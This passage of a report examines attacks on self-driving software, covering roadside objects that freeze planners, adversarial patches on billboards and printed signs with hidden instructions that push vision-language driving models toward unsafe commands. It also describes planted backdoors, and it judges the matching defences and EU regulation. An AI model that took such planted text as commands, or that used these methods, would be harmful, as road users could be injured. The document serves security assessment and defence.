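With the researchers' values of 1 radian for θ and 2.5 metres for L, a car moving at 10 km/h can turn by at most about 10 degrees in a tenth of a second, so a detector that reports a turn of 180 degrees in that time must be wrong. The check flagged 44.5% of 400 attacked scenes. Replacing the implausible states reduced the share of forecasts that crossed the victim's path from 40% to 25%. Running the detector five times with random variations reduced the share to 18%, but took much more computing. Adversarial training of the predictor reduced it only to 35% and made normal forecasts slightly worse. An existing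 check on whether objects move consistently over time detected just 4 of the 400 scenes, because it looks for objects that behave like the wrong kind of road user, and a displaced car still looks like a car.

### Objects that make a planner stop

An attacker may not need to falsify a detection or a forecast. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for situations in which a planner stops or gives up a manoeuvre although a sensible driver would carry on. They expected to find many, because developers prefer too much caution to too little when a single fatal crash can ruin a company.

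The testing tool PlanFuzz generates objects that obey traffic rules and leave the vehicle's path clear, such as boxes beside the lane or bicycles parked off the road. It measures how close the planner is to changing its decision and varies the objects to bring the planner closer to doing so. The tool found nine weaknesses in three planners from the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware. Seven could stop the vehicle permanently, one could keep it from its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop.

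Eight of the nine resulted from overcautious rules or settings, and the ninth was probably a programming error. Autoware, for instance, kept 1.2 metres from any obstacle, so a car slightly more than 2 metres wide needed about 4.5 metres of clear width. Even a motorway lane is only about 3.6 metres wide. In simulation, the vehicle stopped about 10 metres before two cardboard boxes outside its lane and was still there half an hour later. Apollo waited indefinitely at an empty junction because it treated two parked bicycles as traffic that had arrived first.

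In another simulation, a car following closely behind made Apollo give up a lane change, although the target lane was empty. This attack requires the attacker to drive, but not to follow a computed trajectory. Staying close behind is sufficient, and many drivers already do that.

Wan and colleagues tested the Autoware weakness physically with a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside a lane marked out in a car park. For safety, a person drove the car past them while its lidar recorded the scene. The researchers then ran Autoware's detection, tracking and planning software on the recording. The software detected both objects correctly and returned a decision to stop in every frame. As in the cardboard experiment, the car itself never reacted, but the result depended much less on exactly where the objects were placed.

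It's uncertain how far this applies to commercial vehicles. Wan and colleagues mention a video of a Waymo robotaxi that got stuck for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that did not block its way. They suspect the planner was at fault, because the car's display showed the surroundings correctly, but they could not confirm it. There is also no easy remedy, since a smaller margin could make the car less safe. They suggest a margin that shrinks at low speed, but leave its design to future work.

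### Prediction, planning or perception?

An assessor's view of how exposed behaviour prediction is depends partly on which of these attacks they count as attacks on prediction. The table shows where the error arises in each case.

| Attack | Detection | Forecast | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car drives a computed track | Correct | Wrong | Follows the wrong forecast |
| Cardboard around a parked car | Wrong position or heading | Wrong | Follows the wrong forecast |
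| Boxes beside the lane | Correct | Not needed | Stops although the lane is clear |
| A car following closely | Correct | Not needed | Gives up a safe lane change |

The boxes and the following car exploit hand-written planning rules. They don't make a trained model produce a wrong output, so they are not adversarial attacks in the sense used for signs. They still belong in a security assessment because they require little of the attacker. Against an open-source planner, placing boxes at the roadside might score 3 points for requiring some proficiency and 1 for an easy window of opportunity, and the total of 4 means high feasibility.

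The cardboard around the parked car is harder to classify. It acts on perception, but a one-metre error in a parked car's position would often be harmless if the predictor did not turn it into movement, so Lou and colleagues have good reason to call it an attack on prediction. The assumptions are the same as for the driven attack, except that the window of opportunity is easy instead of moderate. Again leaving out elapsed time, the attack scores 11 points with a surrogate, for a best possible rating of high, and 18 with confidential information, for a best possible rating of medium. Both ratings are one level above those of the driven attack.

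In a TARA, it should matter less whether an attack is labelled as one on perception or on prediction, because needless braking in traffic is the same damage scenario whichever component causes it. The label becomes a problem if a manufacturer divides the work by component. The perception team may then tolerate an error of a metre while the prediction team assumes that no outsider can change its input, so neither team examines the attack that uses the cardboard.

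## Does exposure change when one model does the whole driving task?

A rating for traffic sign recognition assumes that the car has a component that reads signs. Some developers instead train a single model to do most or all of the driving task, and a car built this way may have no separate sign reader, lane detector or predictor to rate. An outsider can still reach the same signs, road surfaces and roadside objects, but using a single model changes how a misleading object affects the driving and whether anything in the car can catch the error.

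### Two kinds of joint model

An end-to-end driving model takes in sensor data and outputs either a path or steering, accelerator and brake commands. Developers train its parts together. Each part passes features to the next. These are long lists of numbers without a fixed meaning such as "speed limit 50". *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* surveys open-source agents from a public competition in the driving simulator CARLA. Early agents often predicted commands directly. Later ones mostly predict waypoints, a series of points to drive through, and a conventional controller steers the car along them.

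A vision-language model takes in images and text and produces text. When it is used for driving, that text describes the scene and recommends an action, such as braking. The research system DriveLM runs such a model through a chain of questions about what is ahead and what other road users will do, and then selects an action. Developers hope that training on huge general datasets will help these models handle situations that their driving data do not cover.

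Outsiders cannot easily tell which cars on the road work this way. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, gives Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving as the best example of the trend. Citing company material from 2022, it describes them as using cameras without lidar or radar, and deep learning all the way from images to control. This second-hand account of four-year-old software does not show what Tesla or any other carmaker uses in late 2026.

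### What a joint model changes for an attacker

In a car with separate components, the planner receives a list of objects, signs and lanes. A poster at a bus stop can affect the path only if it changes something on that list. An end-to-end model plans the path from the image without such a list, so a change anywhere in view may affect the driving, even if every sign, lane marking and pedestrian looks the same.

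Engineers also lose some ways to check the model's output. They can compare a detected speed limit with a map, or test whether a tracked car has turned faster than a car can turn. If the model outputs neither a limit nor a track, they can check only the final path and speed. They can still use a map to detect a planned speed of 80 km/h where the limit is 30, but not to detect that the model has failed to respond to a temporary sign.

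Other changes make the attacker's work harder. With no label to target, the attacker has to push the path itself in the desired direction, and the path depends on everything else in the scene. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents* recorded images while driving each agent past a chosen spot several times, then designed a patch for that spot. By contrast, a sticker designed for a type of sign may work on any sign of that type.

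Surrogate models could become less useful to an attacker if a company trains an end-to-end model on its own fleet's recordings, because the result may be unlike any public model. But if several companies build on the same public foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others adapt, surrogates could become more useful, since an attacker can download a model similar to the one in the car.

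### Attacks on end-to-end drivers in simulation

Closed-loop tests, in which the model's commands move the simulated car, are the most informative here. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents* reports such tests on three competition agents from 2021 and 2022 (NEAT, TCP and Rails), none of which is known to run in a real vehicle. The researchers, who knew the models' parameters, placed a patch on a simulated road, and all three agents stopped in front of it. TCP drove past two other patches, one of random noise and one that was optimised but not corrected for the simulator's lighting.

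Patches meant to steer the car out of its lane failed against TCP and NEAT, although they changed the paths that the models predicted. Both agents have a fixed rule that steers the car towards the satellite-guided route if the predicted path heads too far away from the next point on it. When the researchers switched off TCP's rules, the patch pushed the car out of its lane. NEAT kept steering correctly even without its rules, probably because of its controller. TCP's route rules alone made a steering attack impossible at 30% or more of the locations in the simulated town.

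Although the model was easy to fool, the car was not easy to steer off course. The rules did not prevent false stops, possibly because a route shows which way the road goes but not whether it is clear. The experiment also provides little evidence about printed patches outdoors, because the researchers disabled the simulator's lighting effects on the patch.

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked the camera instead of the scene. They simulated the blur that sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's image stabiliser, and tested two end-to-end agents on one 1.1-kilometre route. The driving score is the percentage of the route that the agent completes, multiplied by a penalty for each violation. Hitting a pedestrian halves the score, and running a red light multiplies it by 0.7.

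| Blurred images | Transfuser's score | Interfuser's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Both agents also use lidar, which the attack left untouched, but it did not protect them. A car that merges its sensors inside a learned model can therefore still depend heavily on one of them. Interfuser's performance fell less in the milder attacks, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to its safety controller, which limits the actions the model can take. The same controller made Interfuser drive so cautiously that it ran out of time on the route even when there was no attack.

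Small differences in these scores mean little. Under simulated electromagnetic interference, for example, Transfuser scored 13 when weak interference hit every fourth image but 100 when stronger interference did, and Interfuser sometimes scored higher under attack than without one. The collapse in scores under continuous blur is much too large to be chance. But an attacker would have to keep suitable equipment aimed at a moving car, so the result is much better evidence of the agents' sensitivity than of their exposure.

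A joint model also remains exposed to the movements of other road users. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tested two end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD, in more than 500 recorded traffic situations to which the researchers added vehicles that cut in, braked suddenly or merged fast. Both models drove notably worse than in steady traffic. Any driver could perform these manoeuvres, which were not computed to fool a predictor. They are dangerous, so the attacker runs the same risk of a crash as with separate components.

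### Posters that change a recommendation

*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-source vision-language drivers in CARLA: Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. In one scenario, the car drives at 30 km/h towards a pedestrian on a crossing, with a patch in the advertising panel of a roadside bus shelter. In the other, the car drives at 85 km/h past a patch on a billboard, with a concrete barrier on the car's right. The researchers sampled an image every half second and counted how often the model recommended the targeted unsafe action, such as accelerating towards the pedestrian or turning towards the barrier.

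With the patch, the models gave unsafe advice in 73.5% to 76.0% of images, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without it. The unsafe advice lasted for an average of 6.2 to 7.8 images in a row, or three to four seconds, which is too long for software that only bridges short gaps to correct. Ten metres before the crossing, the patch took up 5% to 7% of the image's width and covered neither the pedestrian nor the road. These results are the most direct evidence that an object with no role in traffic can change what a joint model decides.

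The rates measure recommendations, not collisions, and a car with automatic emergency braking might still have stopped for the pedestrian. The comparison scene had no patch, so the results do not show how much of the effect an ordinary garish poster would have had.

*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an attacker needs to know which model a car uses. The researchers designed a patch using each of the three models and tried it on the other two. The table shows the share of images for which the models gave unsafe advice at the crossing.

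| Patch designed on | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

Every patch also worked well on models it was not designed on, and the one designed on LeapVAD worked slightly better on OmniDrive than on LeapVAD itself. The motorway results were similar, with success rates of 62% to 74% on other models. Combining the answers of several models lowered the success rate by only 8 to 15 percentage points, so a second vision-language model is a weak check on the first.

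Fernandez and colleagues attribute the transfer mainly to similar vision encoders, the part of each model that turns the image into features. They put Dolphins and LeapVAD in one group and OmniDrive in another. The table fits that explanation poorly because transfer was strongest between OmniDrive and LeapVAD, which are in different groups. A shared foundation model could still plausibly help an attacker, but this experiment does not establish that.

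Each patch took about 6,000 queries to design, which is too many to run on a car on the road, but anyone can run them on a public model on their own computer. The attack's feasibility therefore depends on how closely the software in a production car resembles the public models, and neither study tested the patches on a production car. Stickers that had also transferred well between research models had a low success rate on C1 to C4, which is a reason for caution about these patches.

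### Text that the model takes as an instruction

A vision-language model can read text in a scene, and that text may influence it in the same way as its developers' instructions. An attacker can exploit this by hiding an instruction in the material the model processes, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this attack on drone and driving systems, mostly with signs in digital images or a simulator.

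For driving, the researchers used two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model InternVL. They first added signs digitally to street images for DriveLM and measured success on images they had not used to design the signs. They then printed signs for a small robotic laboratory vehicle. A second robot stood in its way, so the correct command was to stop. The attack succeeded if the model output a command to keep going.

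| Test | Model | Wrong command without a sign | Wrong command with a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new street images | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| DriveLM, new street images | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Robot, sign on the obstacle | InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot, sign beside the route | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Robot, sign beside the route | InternVL | 17.4% | 42.1% |

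The signs still worked when printed on paper, in poor light and from different positions. Unlike an adversarial sticker, they don't rely on a delicate pattern of pixels, so any camera image clear enough to read will do. GPT-4o was the more vulnerable of the two models, and Burbano and colleagues think this is because it recognises text better. If they are right, a better model could be more exposed to this attack.

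In one of its explanations, GPT-4o identified the other robot and the danger of a collision, but still recommended moving forward because of the sign. A fixed rule against moving forward whenever the model reports an obstacle ahead would have blocked this command.

The signs did not always work. DriveLM still stopped for pedestrians when shown two plain signs, and one of these texts worked only after the researchers changed its colours. The researchers counted the model's commands on photographs from the robot's camera, so the figures are not collision rates. They also used the models as sold, without training them for driving, so a carmaker's own version might respond differently.

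These signs are easier to notice than a disguised patch because people can read them. But the attack also worked in Chinese and Spanish, and many passers-by would not understand such a sign or see a reason to report it. Developers cannot solve the problem by making the model ignore all text, because a car has to follow a road worker's handwritten sign. The car has no way to verify that the worker is authorized to give instructions.

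### Can context and reasoning protect a car?

The opposite view is that a joint model should be harder to fool, because it can compare a sign with its surroundings. A person who sees a speed limit of 120 outside a school concludes that something is wrong with the sign. A model that receives the whole street scene might also detect the mismatch, which a classifier given only the cropped sign cannot do.

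The strongest figures for this side come from MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*. They trained vision-language models for three tasks: recognising signs, choosing a steering direction and detecting vehicles. They then tested these models and conventional networks against three attacks that other researchers had developed against conventional networks. The attacks reduced the conventional networks' accuracy by 33 to 74 percentage points, and the vision-language models' by less than 8 on average. When shadows fell on German signs, a conventional classifier's accuracy dropped from 96% to 23%, while one of the vision-language models still identified about 98% of the signs.

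This is good evidence that such models resist some attacks, but it does not show that context is the reason. The models received each sign as a single picture, without the surrounding street that could make a false sign look out of place. They also needed the additional training, because none identified more than about 31% of the signs before it.

The result seems to contradict the high success rates of the roadside posters, although several of the same researchers worked on both. A likely explanation is that Fernandez and colleagues optimised their patches on vision-language models, as a determined attacker would. Resistance to attacks designed for other kinds of model is weaker evidence of how a car would fare against an attacker who has prepared for it.

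A carmaker can also get part of the benefit without letting a language model drive. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) used written descriptions of signs to help train ordinary sign classifiers. The finished classifier contains no language model and runs as fast as before. Accuracy rose by up to 12.5 percentage points under shadow attacks and up to 13.2 under attacks with natural light. Against printed patches made with Robust Physical Perturbations, the gain on German signs was only 2 to 5 points, and the classifiers still misread a large share of those signs. Sign recognition remains a separate function, so engineers can still compare its output with a map.

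The evidence so far better supports the view that using one model for the whole driving task widens the exposed surface. That evidence comes from simulated drives and one small robot, but the tests did measure driving decisions. None of these studies tested whether a joint model rejects a sign because it does not fit the street.

### Rating a car without separate functions

In a TARA, the asset for sign recognition was the speed limit it passes on. If a single model outputs no speed limit, the asset becomes the planned path, and the assessor can list what an outsider could change: signs, the road surface, advertising panels and other vehicles. A function-by-function analysis would easily miss the advertising panel, because no separate component is designed to read it. The rating for driver monitoring hardly changes, since its camera still points into the cabin.

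The impact rating can change more than the feasibility rating, because a joint model may act on a misread sign immediately. A printed instruction takes about as much effort as the sticker in the worked example, which scored 5 points. If the attacker also needs confidential information about the carmaker's version of the model, the total rises to 12 points, and feasibility is still high. A patch that works only with the carmaker's own end-to-end model resembles the case that scored 26 points, where feasibility is very low. Like the sticker's score, these scores assume that the attack works on the car, which no one has shown for a production car with a joint model.

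In *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles*, Eslami and Yu (2025) propose that a reasoning model should only suggest manoeuvres, and that a simple program with fixed rules should check each one for collisions, excessive acceleration and breaches of traffic law. They report no experiment, but the rules that kept TCP in its lane are evidence for the idea. The check needs its own information about the surroundings, for instance from radar, because a poster that hides a pedestrian from the joint model would also defeat a check that relied on that model's description of the scene.

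## Have such attacks happened on public roads, and how do engineers and regulators rate them?

There is no publicly confirmed case of a malicious adversarial attack on a vehicle in traffic. The latest official statement on this is in the NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a risk assessment by EU member states, the European Commission and ENISA dated 30 January 2026. The Group knew of no recorded attack directly targeting a vehicle's onboard AI, although the experts it consulted thought such attacks plausible. It does not explain how it searched for incidents, so the statement may reflect only what European authorities had heard of.

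### Errors, demonstrations and traffic cones

A malicious adversarial attack on the road requires a deliberate act, a wrong output from a trained model, and a vehicle in ordinary traffic. Other events can look similar but lack one of these.

| Event | Deliberate? | Wrong model output? | Ordinary traffic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental perception error | No | Yes | Yes |
| Researchers' demonstration | Yes | Yes | No, the researchers control the test |
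| Robotaxi trapped with cones | Yes | No | Yes |
| Malicious adversarial attack | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Fernández Llorca and colleagues write that people generally assume real incidents involving vehicle vision systems are accidents. Their list includes two camera incidents, both classed as benign, from a survey of people who work with AI. Someone would have to investigate each case to establish whether it was an accident.

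Demonstrations can come close to a real attack. The NIS Cooperation Group cites researchers who made a car with driver assistance stop suddenly in the middle of a road by hiding pictures of road signs in an advertisement on a digital billboard. Press coverage can make experiments sound like incidents. TechRadar's *Road markers are a new target for hackers* describes tests with written instructions on signs, similar to those by Burbano and colleagues, but all the tests it describes took place in simulation or under controlled conditions.

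People who want to disrupt robotaxis have used much simpler methods. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, describes a man in Denver who pulls his car in front of Waymo's robotaxis and puts traffic cones around them. He also threw eggs at them seven times in October alone, and Waymo put its total cost at about $2,000. The district attorney's office declined to press charges because it saw no damage. The robotaxis stop because their developers programmed them to treat cones as marking a closed area, so the method doesn't require a model to make a mistake. Someone who only wants to stop a robotaxi therefore has little reason to design an adversarial pattern, although a cone cannot make a car speed up or ignore a stop sign.

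### Why missing reports are weak evidence

After most crashes, nobody examines the car's AI. According to Fernández Llorca and colleagues, police often stop after recording the scene, the damage, the interviews and any traffic violations. A deeper investigation needs data from several devices in the car, and reading them usually takes special software and the manufacturer's help. Investigators may also lack training in automated systems. If a piece of tape made a car read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph, the police might record only that the driver was speeding.

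Some vehicles leave better records. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping at SAE level 3, requires a recorder for data from the system and the driver monitor. These data can help show whether the car or the driver was in control, but not what a sign looked like unless they include camera images. EU rules for driverless vehicles require manufacturers to report incidents. An attack on a robotaxi is therefore more likely to be discovered than one on a level 2 car.

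Incident databases also have gaps. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, depends on submissions from journalists, users and researchers. People do use it, and *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) links 320 of its incidents to 47 AI vendors, but attacks that go unnoticed can't be submitted. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) found that practical standards for reporting and collecting AI security incidents were still missing. Their team included people from Microsoft, the chip company Qualcomm and Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI.

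The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that attacks are rare, as an example with invented figures illustrates. Suppose somebody notices the car's error in one attack out of ten, one in ten of those people reports it as suspicious, and one in ten reports leads an expert to examine the sign before a road crew replaces it. Only one attack in 1,000 would then be confirmed. The chance of having no confirmed case would still be about 90% after 100 attacks (0.999¹⁰⁰), but below 1% after 5,000. On these figures, the lack of confirmed cases makes thousands of attacks unlikely, but there could easily have been a hundred.

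The record is stronger evidence about fatal attacks than about non-fatal ones, because investigators examine fatal crashes more closely. It is also stronger evidence about robotaxis than about private cars, since a company would probably notice if its whole fleet misread the same sign. Even then, the NIS Cooperation Group expects that an attack on onboard AI would be difficult to prove and trace, because the systems are so complex.

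### A performance problem or a security problem?

Fernández Llorca and colleagues report that many AI engineers and other practitioners see evasion more as a performance issue than a security problem, and that conventional security flaws seem to be more common in practice. Both claims come from one survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). Kathrin Grosse worked on both papers, so the later one does not independently confirm the survey's findings.

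The survey began with an open question about the most pressing security challenges in the respondents' work with AI. It then asked respondents whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems, how often, and how they rated the risk of an attack in the next 12 months, from 1 to 5. Later, it described particular attacks and asked whether they were relevant. This order is sensible because respondents had to name their own concerns before the researchers suggested any.

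However, the survey questions were about AI products and systems in general, so the answers may not represent engineers who build sign recognition. Respondents could also report only the attacks they had noticed. The incident record has the same weakness, so the survey cannot independently confirm that attacks are rare.

The practitioners' view is partly reasonable, because a model that copes better with dirty or half-hidden signs may also resist some stickers. But engineers usually measure average performance over ordinary images, whereas an attacker looks for the image on which the model does worst. Treating a misread sign as a performance fault also affects the incident record, because it gives a company little reason to look for an attacker or report an attack.

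### Which functions do auditors consider easy to attack?

In *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (2023), Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues rated ten driving functions to choose one for a trial audit. The team came from the automotive supplier ZF, the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik and the BSI. To rate how applicable attacks on each AI component are, they considered how well an attack scales, whether published demonstrations exist and what access the attacker needs.

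| Function | Attack on the AI component | Safety relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic sign assistant, display only | Simple | Low |
| Lane keeping | Simple | High |
| Collision avoidance | Medium | High |
| Lane changing | Medium | High |
| Road user detection | Medium | High |
| Adaptive cruise control | Complex | High |
| Map-based localisation | Complex | High |
| Driver monitoring | Unrealistic | Medium |
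| Behaviour prediction | Unrealistic | High |
| Planning the overall route | Unrealistic | None |

The top of this list makes sense because outsiders can easily reach signs and lane markings. But calling the attacks "simple" overstates how reliably they work, since most failed in the car park test by Wang and colleagues.

The ratings at the bottom of the list need more qualification. The rating for driver monitoring is fair if the attacker is a stranger, but not if the driver wants to fool the system. The "unrealistic" rating for behaviour prediction now looks too strong, because Lou and colleagues have since misled a predictor with cardboard beside a parked car, although only in recordings made at low speed. The ratings also depend partly on how much researchers have published about each function, and Alagarswamy and colleagues stress that every rating is relative to the other functions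 in the list.

They chose the sign assistant for the audit because it was simple to test. They had drawn up 50 requirements and applied three to a classifier trained on 43 types of German sign. One requirement limits the worst-case error, which they interpreted as accuracy above 90%. On 2,580 images with simulated heavy rain, the classifier's accuracy was about 79%, so it failed. Under a digital attack that takes many small gradient steps, its accuracy was about 21%.

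The same classifier met the other two requirements. Its training and test images were independent of each other, and a check of 60 images per sign type showed that its decisions depended mainly on the centre of the image, where the sign's symbol is. A classifier can therefore be easy to fool even when it relies on the right part of a sign.

These accuracy figures are weak evidence about production cars, because the classifier was a standard research network trained without any added variation in the images. Alagarswamy and colleagues give the size of the permitted change as 0.3, without a unit, so it is unclear how visible the attack was. They consider tests of physical attacks more important. Still, the audit shows that a regulator could set a pass mark for attacks in the same way as for bad weather.

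The regulator would also have to specify the attack. Fernández Llorca and colleagues found no scientific agreement on how to limit the changes an attacker may make to a vehicle's input. They recommend giving an independent auditor confidential access to the model, because a test without it could miss the worst case. They also want audits to include targeted and untargeted attacks.

The BSI also uses traffic signs as its main example. Its web page *Automated driving as an AI application area*, from about 2023, has one diagram of an attack that makes an AI system classify a stop sign as a 100 km/h speed limit, and another of a backdoor triggered by a yellow sticky note. The agency writes that an attacker can "easily" produce the stop sign attack. This is true of a digital image but much less so of a printed patch, as Hamon and Junklewitz found.

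The BSI wants AI systems to show "maximum resilience" against such attacks, and to use context to recognise when a sign is only a projection on a building or an image on a billboard. This is advice, and a manufacturer cannot tell from "maximum resilience" what result would be good enough. The agency describes the audit project as a first step towards a Technical Guideline, which could specify that result.

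### Where the EU assessment places AI attacks

For the EU assessment, national experts identified 107 risks and rated each for impact and likelihood. They gave fourteen the highest combination they used, "critical" impact and "medium" likelihood. One of these is that an attacker changes how an automated driving system functions "through adversarial techniques". The fourteen also include manipulated software updates and a hostile state putting pressure on a carmaker, but the evidence behind these risks differs.

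| Risk | What researchers have shown | Real incidents the Group describes |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs to onboard AI | Altered signs, projected images, laser attacks on lidar | None |
| Remote access to vehicle controls | Control of steering and brakes in 2015, followed by a recall of 1.4 million vehicles | None |
| Attacks through cloud systems | Unlocking a car and starting its engine with only its number plate | Mainly data theft and accidental data loss |
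| Attacks on charging stations | Only 12% of 235 fast-charging systems used a standard form of encryption | Attackers disabled several stations |
| Remote access by the manufacturer | An undisclosed function that could stop an electric bus | A manufacturer disabled its stolen tractors in Ukraine in 2022 |

The real incidents in the table all involve conventional computer security or access that the manufacturer already had, which agrees with the practitioners' experience. Remote attacks can also affect far more vehicles than a sticker can, because a manipulated update could reach a whole fleet. The equal ratings do not reflect this difference. Outsiders cannot check what "medium" likelihood means, because the Group describes its method in an internal document.

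The NIS Cooperation Group concludes that existing type-approval rules address adversarial attacks if manufacturers implement them adequately. It considers the rules insufficient for suppliers that a foreign government could coerce, and mainly recommends reducing dependence on such suppliers. The assessment accompanies the European Commission's *Toolbox to improve ICT supply chain security*, published on 13 February 2026.

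Another of the 14 risks concerns both AI and suppliers. A hostile state could change an automated driving system during training so that it behaves dangerously only in certain situations abroad, or after a particular command. The developer would plant this backdoor, so the attacker would not need to insert images into someone else's training data. An audit with adversarial signs would probably miss it. Fernández Llorca and colleagues recommend checking every production model for backdoors but describe reliable detection as an open research question.

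### What the rules require

None of the main rules for vehicles in the EU sets a specific test with adversarial inputs that a car must pass.

| Document | Legal force for carmakers in the EU | What it requires or recommends |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding through type approval | Risk assessment and evidence of protection |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | A specification, not a law | Recommends robustness testing |
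| EU AI Act | Indirect, through type-approval rules | Robustness and cybersecurity, without a set adversarial test |
| EU assessment of 2026 | Advisory | Considers the risk in existing risk management |
| BSI trial audit | None | Tests against a worst case, which can be an attack |

UN Regulation 155 is the most important of these for security. A manufacturer must comply with it to obtain type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle model. It must run a management system to identify threats throughout the vehicle's life, introduce protective measures and monitor whether they work. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, exempts vehicles because Regulation 155 covers them.

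Experts disagree about how well the regulation covers attacks on AI. The NIS Cooperation Group points out that the regulation's list of threats includes manipulated and false sensor inputs, and that manufacturers must show how they detect and prevent them. Alagarswamy and colleagues write that the regulation does not consider the special features of AI. Both statements can be true, because a manufacturer could protect its sensors thoroughly against false laser pulses without testing the car on an altered sign. When a car passes a speed limit sign with tape on it, the camera records the sign correctly and the error arises in the model.

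ISO/SAE 21434, which supplies the TARA procedure, has a similar gap. It requires a risk assessment but, according to Alagarswamy and colleagues, contains no specific guidance for AI-based systems.

ISO/PAS 8800 deals specifically with AI safety in road vehicles. Pavlitska and colleagues consider it the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning. It recommends robustness testing, redundancy and more varied training data. But robustness can also mean resistance to rain or glare, so a manufacturer could run some robustness tests without simulating an attack. Pavlitska and colleagues also mention UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles that names adversarial weaknesses and requires rigorous arguments for any claim that the vehicle is safe.

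The AI Act affects cars through an amendment to Regulation 2019/2144, the EU's general vehicle safety regulation. Type-approval rules for AI systems that are safety components must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Commission develops the detailed requirements for driving systems in separate legal acts, which could introduce an adversarial test.

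The vehicle rules may come later than the NIS Cooperation Group expected. The Group gave 2 August 2027 as the date for their full implementation. But in July 2026, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that the EU had moved the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

It is also uncertain which driving functions count as safety components. In the draft Act that Fernández Llorca and colleagues examined, the term covers parts that fulfil a safety function and parts whose failure endangers people. They argue that this should include almost every AI system an automated vehicle needs to drive, but they do not consider warnings alone relevant to safety. By that reasoning, a sign assistant that only displays the speed limit might fall outside the rules, although it is one of the easiest functions to attack. The case for counting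 the same model as a safety component would be much stronger if it controlled the car's speed.

Authorities may not need a new law to test cars against such attacks. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that newer EU rules for automated driving cover a wide range of operating conditions without limiting the possible test cases, and that authorities can retest vehicles already on sale. An authority could therefore drive a production car past altered signs, as researchers have done. But a failure would have legal consequences only if the authority first established that altered signs are among the conditions the car must handle.
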